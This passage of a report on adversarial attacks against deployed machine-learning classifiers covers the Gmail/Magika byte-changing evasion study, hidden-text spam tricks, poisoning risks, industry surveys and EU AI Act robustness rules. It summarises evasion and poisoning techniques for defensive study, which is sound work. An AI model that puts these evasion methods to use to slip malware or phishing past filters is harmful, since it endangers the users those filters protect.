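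A team can keep daily updates and avoid this by mixing each day's files with a large sample of older ones, as elShehaby and Matrawy did to stop their detectors from forgetting earlier attacks. If the older sample holds 950 clean files, the same burst of 50 makes up less than 5% of the training data. The detector then adapts more slowly to real drift, so the team has to weigh the malware it would miss in the meantime against the added protection from poisoning.

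## Attacks and tests on deployed systems

Most of the experiments described so far attacked a classifier on its own. A deployed classifier is usually part of a larger product, where other programs select its inputs and act on its output. An attacker may fool the classifier but be caught by another part of the product, or may bypass the classifier altogether. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) similarly argues that it is unclear how the standard robustness test applies to real deployments.

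### A test of Gmail's malware scanning

Gmail first runs a quick check on attachments for signs of known malware. A *router* then identifies each file's type and sends it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs, because running every scanner on every file would take too much computing power. One of Gmail's routers is Magika, an open-source neural network from Google. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could make Magika misidentify the type of a malware file so that the file would not reach the right scanner.

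Google's file-type classifier Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file: 512 each from the start, middle and end. At the time, Gmail ran the same version that Google had published, so the testers had the exact weights of the production model. They attacked 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognised, and used gradients to choose which bytes to change. Changing five bytes made Magika misidentify about 90% of the files. Some of those changes would break a real file, so the team repeated the attack on seven common formats and altered only bytes that don't affect how a file works. Under this restriction, the attack needed 13 bytes to succeed 90% of the time, and with more changes it always succeeded.

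The 90% figure refers to files that Magika misidentified, not malware that Gmail delivered. Nasr and colleagues describe one successful delivery through the whole pipeline, a malicious PDF that they sent to their own account with Google's permission. They chose a sample that popular antivirus scanners missed. To get past Gmail's other file-type checks, they also made a change that left the file harder to open on some computers.

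The team then looked for a defence. They now assumed that Google would keep the production weights secret, but that the attacker had the open-source version and could train copies of it on similar data.

| Defence | Result against an attacker who trains copies |
|---|---|
| Retrain with a different random seed | 35% success with 10 bytes and one copy; more copies brought it close to the white-box rate |
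| Secretly change which bytes the model reads | Over 90% success with enough copies |
| Adversarial training | Nearly 100% success once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had allowed for |
| Encrypt the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them | 20% success with 50 bytes and 512 copies |

Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy, from 99% to 97% with a budget of 10 bytes and to below 90% with 15 bytes. This version of adversarial training was weaker than the usual one because the team generated the training examples against the public model instead of the model they were training, so the result doesn't show how well the usual method would have worked.

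Google deployed the encryption defence in Gmail. The defence encrypts each file's bytes with one round of AES, a standard cipher that normally uses at least ten rounds, and trains the model on the output. An attacker's copy, trained with a different key, learns different patterns, so changes that fool the copy rarely fool the original. The encryption adds less than a microsecond per file. Using more rounds made the model much less accurate.

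The drop in attack success from 90% with 13 bytes to 20% with 50 bytes overstates the improvement, because the first attacker had the production weights and the second had neither the weights nor the key. A fairer comparison is with the other defences in the table, where the attacker also had to rely on copies and could still succeed most of the time. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access or enough queries could still beat the new system. The defence also depends on keeping the key secret, and replacing a leaked key requires training a new model.

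### The argument that attackers don't use gradients

Nasr and colleagues accept that there are very few known cases of attackers using gradients against a production system. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers rarely need them. The paper grew out of a 2022 research seminar where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess".

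Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples, and experts had to sort them by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small number of the others, the researchers found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades and that require no access to the model, but no sign that anyone had used gradients.

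But these samples are poorly suited to finding gradient attacks, because they include only pages that the detector was unsure about. An attacker with gradients can push a page so far past the boundary that the detector classifies it as legitimate with high confidence, and nobody would then send it to an expert. The study is good evidence that simple tricks can trouble a modern detector, but weak evidence about how often attackers use more sophisticated methods. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

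The second case is Facebook's spam detection system, which has four layers. The first layers block bulk attacks, including those that rely on sending many queries. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. Because the system combines the results of several layers and doesn't respond at once, a spammer may not learn which message triggered a block, or even that a classifier was involved. Query-only attacks such as Square Attack need that feedback.

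The third case is a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an attack algorithm. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries is a poor way to measure the effort an attack takes, because it leaves out people's time. They also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences, and found only three that gave any cost in money.

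### Replies to the argument

Nasr and colleagues agree that attackers choose the easiest method, but argue that a gradient attack can be the easiest. Disguising malware from a specialised scanner takes a lot of work, while fooling Magika took a few bytes and a standard algorithm. This is plausible, although they didn't measure how long either approach takes. They add that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep the ones that work. A weakness found with gradients can therefore matter even if attackers don't use gradients themselves.

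The two teams differ less about defences. Both think a defence is useful if it forces attackers to use more resources, and Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge. Gmail's encryption is one such defence.

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, build on the argument in a different way. If gradient attacks on intrusion detectors are impractical, they reason, an expensive defence such as adversarial training is poor value, and a well-chosen simple model might be enough. They tested about 2,200 combinations of network depth, number of features and other settings. Their preferred detector has one hidden layer, 30 features and ReLU, a common function that turns negative signals inside the network into zero. At a budget of 0.5, gradient attacks succeeded against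 it less than 30% of the time. They succeeded more than half the time against adversarially trained networks with four or five hidden layers and all 123 features.

Having fewer features helps because the attacker has fewer small changes to add up, as the linear example with 1,000 inputs showed. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, which is more worrying because it means the detector may not be robust at all. Ordinary image classifiers commonly use ReLU too, and strong attacks reduce their accuracy to zero. The paper tested only three gradient attacks, and these results can't distinguish masking from robustness. It also didn't include an adversarially trained version of the small network, which would have shown whether the defence adds anything to a simple design.

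elShehaby and Matrawy did not test the attacks they consider most practical, which are blind changes made without gradients or queries. They also cite Apruzzese and colleagues to support the claim that there is no evidence of anyone using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. But that study's cases concern phishing and spam, and elShehaby and Matrawy noted in their earlier paper that it was not mainly about intrusion detection.

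### Recorded attacks and staged ones

The non-profit organisation MITRE published *ATLAS*, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in 2020 and updated it as recently as July 2026. MITRE labels each case an *incident* if the attackers were malicious and an *exercise* if researchers staged it.

The security company Trend Micro describes one of its contributions to ATLAS as "a real-world data poisoning attack", but MITRE lists the same case as an exercise. Trend Micro's researchers found more than 8,000 software storage sites that their owners had left open to the internet, about 70% of which let outsiders change the contents. Some held AI models that an attacker could have replaced. This is a serious weakness, but the danger is mainly model poisoning rather than data poisoning, and the ATLAS entry doesn't record anyone using it to cause harm.

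The table adds cases from *Too salty to handle*, an October 2025 report by Cisco's threat research group, Talos, and from the review in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023).

| Case | Date | Attackers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered logos on phishing pages | 2022 | Malicious | MITRE |
| Hidden text in spam and phishing emails | 2024–2025 | Malicious | Cisco Talos |
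| Faked faces at a Chinese tax office | Reported in 2021 | Malicious | Raff and colleagues |
| Harmless text added to malware to evade the antivirus product Cylance | 2019 | Researchers | Raff and colleagues |
| Copy of Proofpoint's spam filter used to evade the original | Company responded in 2020 | Researchers | Raff and colleagues |

**Altered logos.** Phishers edited brand logos by hand so that a commercial detector would not recognise which company a page was imitating. The logo-comparison model missed the pages, but according to MITRE, other parts of the system flagged them. A second check helps most when it fails on different inputs from the first. If one check misses 30% of phishing pages and another misses 20%, both miss 6% if their errors are independent, but as many as 20% if the same pages evade both. Google's phishing-page detector also uses two classifiers, and a page must get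 past both. Miao (2023) found that an evasion technique published for an earlier version still worked on one of them.

**Hidden text.** Cisco Talos tracked emails from March 2024 to July 2025 in which attackers had added text that the recipient can't see but a filter may read. Some attackers split up brand names with invisible characters. One phishing email in English contained hidden French words, which confused the language detection in Microsoft's mail service. The attackers needed no access to the filters, only guesses about what they check. This is a modern form of the word-padding attacks spammers were trying in 2004. Cisco Talos found hidden text far more often in spam than in legitimate mail, but doesn't report how many emails got through because of it.

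Fraudsters used stolen photographs to make moving fakes of other people's faces and fool a Chinese government tax system that used facial recognition to confirm who was submitting an invoice. They obtained $77 million. MITRE also records the sale in 2024 of ProKYC, a tool that makes fake identity documents and selfie videos for opening accounts at financial companies. Robustness to small perturbations would not have stopped either attack, because a good fake looks like the right person and the task was to tell a live face from a forged one.

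None of these malicious attacks poisoned a classifier's training data. The best-known malicious poisoning that Raff and colleagues mention targeted Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter messages. Users taught it to write racist ones. MITRE lists Carlini and colleagues' test with expired web domains as an exercise.

### Controls around the model

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations should protect the system around a classifier before they pay for a robust one. They compare the two options with a simple cost model. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. Leaving aside the cost of training, the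 two models cost the same when

cₙ · (1 − p) · z = cₐ · p · (A − z)

The left side is the harm from the extra ordinary errors, and the right side is the harm avoided when attacks fail. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to z = A × p. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, robustness is worth having only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the limit rises to about 8.7 points.

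The assumption about the robust model overstates its accuracy under attack. For the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, it puts the break-even point at about 8% attacked images, while their measured robust accuracy puts it at about 15%. But the calculation treats p, the share of images attacked, as fixed, and attackers may send more attacks once they learn that a classifier is easy to fool.

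Instead of robustness, Raff and colleagues recommend controls such as these:

- Require users to register or prove their identity before the classifier accepts their inputs.
- Add hand-written rules that an attacker can't easily get around.
- Have people check a random sample of the classifier's decisions.
- Sign each training example and its label cryptographically, so that later tampering shows.

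One suggested defence against the tax fraud is to register people in person and give each one a cryptographic key. The fraudsters would then have needed the key as well as the face, however good their fakes were. With a more accurate face classifier, they could have kept improving the fakes.

An easy way to try to mislead a spam filter is to hide extra words in an email. Cisco Talos recommends removing invisible text before the filter reads the message. If this works, it stops the attack whatever words the spammer hides, and the filter needs no retraining. But spammers can hide text in many ways, including tiny fonts, colours that match the background and zero-width boxes, and the program that removes it has to recognise them all. It can't block every email with hidden content, because legitimate senders hide parts of a message to suit different screen sizes. Spammers can also put the misleading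 words in plain view at the bottom of the message, so the filter itself still has to cope with them.

Raff and colleagues concede that controls were not enough for Cylance, because anyone could install the product, study it, and find text that made it treat a file as harmless. They call robust machine learning one of the few viable remedies in that case. They also recommend robust models for governments, for banks and other valuable targets, and for companies that supply models for other companies' products.

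The Gmail study also undermines their claim that white-box attacks are impractical for most organisations. They reason that an attacker who can steal a model's weights usually has easier ways to do harm, but Google had published the weights of a model it was using, so an attacker would not have needed to steal them. They also rate poisoning as unrealistic, which is hard to reconcile with how cheaply an attacker can buy control of images in a public dataset, or with malware detectors that retrain on files anyone can submit.

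### What the records leave out

An attack enters the record only if someone notices it, works out what happened and publishes an account. The most effective evasions are the least likely to be noticed. Suppose phishers make 1,000 pages with crude tricks and 50 with gradient-based methods, and a detector flags 90% of the first group but only 10% of the second. It would flag 900 crude pages and 5 gradient-based ones, so gradient-based pages would appear to make up about 0.6% of attacks, even though they make up 31% of the 145 pages that got through.

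Defenders also can't tell how an attack was made just by noticing it. An altered logo looks much the same whether a person found the change by trial and error or an algorithm computed it. Poisoning is even harder to trace, because the damage may appear months after the data arrived, in a model trained on millions of examples from many sources.

Incident catalogues can't supply attack rates either. ATLAS depends on people submitting cases, and Trend Micro reported that MITRE had accepted only 31 since 2020. Companies have reasons to keep successful attacks private, while researchers and security vendors have reasons to publicise what they find. Some recorded attacks on AI don't target a classifier. *MITRE ATLAS* (Liaghati, 2025), a talk on recent cases, included malicious attacks on the systems that host AI models.

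The random checks that Raff and colleagues recommend can narrow this gap because they include decisions that nobody had reason to question. If reviewers examine 3,000 randomly chosen emails that a filter let through and find no attacks, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. At a company that receives a million emails daily, that could still mean up to 1,000 attacks a day, and the estimate assumes that the reviewers can recognise an attack.

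## What organisations do and what rules require

Surveys can reveal unpublicised attacks and whether developers test classifiers for adversarial weaknesses before release. Hardly any developers surveyed so far do. From December 2027, EU law will require developers of some AI systems to address data poisoning and adversarial examples, but it sets no minimum score for those systems.

### How many teams test

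For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. They spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each one. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their models. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. Many security analysts assumed that popular libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already protected models against attack.

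Most of these organisations worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare, government and banking, which have more reason than most to worry about attackers, so other industries were probably no better prepared.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. Only one had tested a model for adversarial weaknesses, and none monitored a model for such attacks. Nearly half didn't know the subject existed. The job advertisement didn't mention security, so an interest in it is unlikely to have affected who applied. But 21 freelancers are too few to give a rate for the whole industry, and several of them forecast sales or estimated property values. Attackers may have little opportunity to alter the inputs in that work, so a missing test matters less there than it does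 for a malware detector.

The interviews are more useful for explaining why teams don't test. Participants often didn't know whose job it was to protect the model. Some trusted training data without knowing how colleagues or clients had collected it, which does little to protect against poisoning. One participant, whose company offered its models through a public interface, believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's servers to use adversarial examples, but query-only attacks need no such access. Another invited colleagues to try to break each new model, offering a treat if they succeeded. That can expose odd failures, but people typing in unusual inputs are unlikely to find a small crafted change that fools the model.

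### Attacks that practitioners fear and attacks they report

When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would hurt each organisation most, ten chose data poisoning, four chose backdoors and only two chose adversarial examples. A perturbation test therefore provides little information about the attacks that worried these organisations most. The answers don't show that poisoning is more common, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that people may have been thinking of Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

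Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found a similar preference in a much smaller group. Of eight professionals who had worked with neural networks, five picked poisoning as the most likely attack and two picked evasion. The full survey had 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference, and five had come across security weaknesses in machine-learning projects. Those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, but this result comes from six statistical tests on 12 people, and only one would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The study's academic half asked 15 students to try two training exercises, one of which involved poisoning a chatbot. Since the two groups did different things, the study doesn't compare them directly, and it doesn't cover how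 either group tests a model before release.

For evidence of actual attacks, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners anonymously. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented an AI system or workflow at their organisation. Their descriptions give a different impression:

| What the 24 people described | Replies |
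|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other security problems, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Two of the three evasion cases were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the clearest poisoning case, a partner company's employees were labelling training data and feared that automation would replace them. They stalled or sabotaged the work, which filtering files from the internet would not have prevented.

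Another participant described a case that looked like poisoning but involved no attacker. A badly configured filter left one malware family over-represented in the data, and the retrained model performed worse than the previous one.

Five cases among 139 people can't be treated as an attack rate, because people can report only what they noticed and may mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. Grosse and colleagues also recruited some participants from an online community for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, whose members probably know more about attacks than most developers. If the researchers had asked about "circumventions" of AI without requesting details, they would have overstated the number of evasion and poisoning attacks almost fivefold.

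### What outsiders can reach

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of what people outside practitioners' companies could see or change. 271 practitioners answered at least part of the questionnaire. Only 4.1% gave outsiders both the model and a way to submit inputs, which a white-box evasion attack needs. Another 34.6% let outsiders submit inputs but kept the model private.

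More than a third of participants allowed outsiders no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, although eight of the 11 published query-only attacks in the comparison need a number in that range. A tester should therefore find out the real limit before choosing an attack. Relying on that limit for security would still be unwise, because the company can change it later and an attacker may be able to open several accounts.

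Access to training data is harder to judge. About 72% of participants said that outsiders couldn't access theirs, but fewer than half of those were sure that none of it came from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters of it from public sources. An attacker could poison public data before the company collects it. Almost half of all participants also fine-tuned third-party models, which may contain a backdoor.

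The survey also suggests that image benchmarks are a poor match for much of what companies build. More than half of the participants used between 10 and 1,000 features, while a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072.

Grosse and colleagues give a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is based on the assumption of a random sample. They recruited through personal contacts, social media and online groups, so the true error could be larger. The answers also cover only the access that companies meant to give. The 4.1% excludes attackers who steal the weights or train a good copy of the model, so the low figure is not a reason to skip white-box tests.

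### What Article 15 requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in machinery. An ordinary spam filter is not on the list. The text of the relevant article, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires developers to:

- design the system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life
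- declare its accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use
- make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults
- limit *feedback loops* if it keeps learning in use, so that biased outputs don't distort its later inputs
- protect it against outsiders who try to change its behaviour, with measures "where appropriate" against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples.

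The requirement to perform consistently matters for a classifier that its developer retrains, because a test of the first version can't show that later versions still meet the requirement. The rule on feedback loops also seems relevant to a classifier that trains on labels it produced.

The EU AI Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than machine-learning researchers do. In research, according to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the word covers unwanted changes in a model's output whether or not an attacker causes them. Article 15 of the Act deals with errors and faults under robustness, and with poisoning and adversarial examples under cybersecurity. A developer looking for the rules on perturbation tests should therefore start with the cybersecurity standard.

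Article 15 doesn't name a norm, a perturbation budget, an attack or a minimum robust accuracy, so a developer whose image classifier has 44% robust accuracy can't tell from the text whether that is appropriate. It does require the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring. Grosse and colleagues consider the words "where appropriate" crucial, because not every attack is possible against every system. A developer could also use those words to argue that an inconvenient test isn't needed.

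The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. It also repeats a provision of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. Under this provision, a high-risk system that meets that Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's formal declaration covers that part.

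### Where the standards stand

Standards are supposed to turn phrases like "appropriate level" into something a developer can check. The European Commission has asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, with separate specifications for robustness and cybersecurity. A company that follows a *harmonised* standard gets a presumption of conformity, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. This means authorities start by assuming that the company complies with the requirements the standard covers.

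The draft standard most relevant to perturbation tests is prEN 18282, on cybersecurity, which covers data poisoning and adversarial examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, it is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protective measure is adequate. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) records that the draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026. In July it was still in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg. By then, CEN and CENELEC had published a standard for the AI Act on quality management, which concerns how a company organises its work.

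To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the usual formal vote if the consultation went well. Any comments would then have to wait for the next version. A first edition could therefore appear with known problems, so developers should record which edition they followed.

Other standards bodies offer help with methods. The published ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess a network, and its second covers formal methods, which aim to prove properties of the network. The NIST vocabulary of attacks and defences helps a tester describe a threat model, but it isn't a test procedure. EN 304 223, from the European standards organisation ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems, including a requirement that developers test a system before release and again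 after a major update. If a classifier changes every month, the team would have to decide which updates are major. None of these documents gives a minimum robust accuracy.

### A specimen release record

Without a required score, a team has to justify its own decision to release a classifier. It should write down enough for another tester to repeat the work and reach the same decision. The table gives an example for an invented malware detector that a team retrains monthly.

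| Entry | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Release | Version 14, to replace version 13 |
| Threat model | The attacker knows the weights, can query the detector without limit and wants malware to pass as harmless. They can add content to a file, up to 10% of its size, but can't remove any. |
| Pass marks, set before testing | At least 94% of unaltered malware caught; at most 1% false alarms; at least 60% of malware caught under every attack; at most 3% of malicious files newly vulnerable |
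| Test inputs | 2,000 malicious and 10,000 harmless files, all newer than the training data |
| Attacks | Padding chosen by gradient: in-house code, version 2.3, 100 steps, 5 restarts. Padding chosen by queries: in-house code, version 1.8, 5,000 queries per file. Testers ran every altered file to check that it still worked. |
| Unaltered files | 1,900 malicious files caught (95%); 50 false alarms (0.5%) |
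| Files under attack | 1,450 withstood the first attack, 1,380 the second and 1,300 both (65%) |
| Comparison with version 13 | 1,200 files withstood both attacks on both versions, 100 only on version 14, 80 only on version 13, and 620 on neither |
| New training data | 24,000 files from customers, 12,000 from a public scanning service and 4,000 from honeypots, with a hash, source and date for each |
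| Poisoning trial | 200 poisoned files planted in a copy of the data; filters removed 150; the trigger then worked on 60 of 2,000 test files (3%) |
| Decision | Do not release: 4% of files are newly vulnerable, and the limit is 3% |
| Events that require a new test | Any change to the weights, the features, the filters or the data sources; a new published attack on this type of detector; a confirmed evasion |

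Version 14 catches 65% of malware under attack, up from 64% for version 13. It still fails because it misses 80 files under attack that version 13 caught, which the team can see only because it kept the result for every file. Before rejecting the update, the team might attack version 13 again, in case it caught some of the 80 only by chance.

The details of the attacks matter because the same attack can be strong in one software library and weak in another. If the team learns, even long after release, that the public scanning service supplied poisoned files in March, it can use the training data entry to find every version trained on them. The entry also shows that 30% of the new data came from a source anyone can contribute to.

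### The dispute over fixed pass marks

Regulators or standards bodies could replace the team's own pass marks with a common test and pass mark, which would make products easier to compare. If one company reports 70% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 under PGD, and another reports 50% at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a buyer can't tell which classifier is more robust because the budgets and attacks differ.

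A fixed mark is also easier to enforce. An inspector who thinks a classifier falls short of an "appropriate level" of robustness has to argue the point with the company that built it. If the law requires 60% and the classifier scores 52%, they have much less to argue about. The company also can't choose an easier perturbation budget after seeing its results.

The main objection is that developers would train their classifiers to pass the test. In the malware experiment by Li and colleagues, for example, a rule based on a standard PGD attack would have favoured a detector that missed more unaltered malware and was hardly better at stopping attacks that edited real programs.

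A company can also pass by luck if it tests enough versions of a classifier. If it tests 20 versions, each with a true robust accuracy of 58%, against a pass mark of 60% on 1,000 test inputs, each version has about a 10% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Raising the required score to 63%, to allow for sampling error, cuts this to below 2%. Testing the chosen version again on fresh inputs would also help, because its earlier luck wouldn't carry over.

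Fixed pass marks also go out of date as attacks improve. Two of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein re-tested would have met a 60% mark on their published scores, but both fell below 40% under AutoAttack. A rule would have to specify whether products already on sale must pass the stronger test, and how soon.

A single pass mark suits some systems better than others, because attackers have very different levels of access to them. One alternative is to fix the method and the reporting but let the pass mark depend on the use. This keeps scores comparable, although inspectors would still have to judge whether the developer had chosen the right category. Another is to have an independent tester run additional attacks that the developer doesn't know in advance. This makes it harder to train for the test, but a developer could no longer be sure, before submitting a classifier, that it would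 pass.
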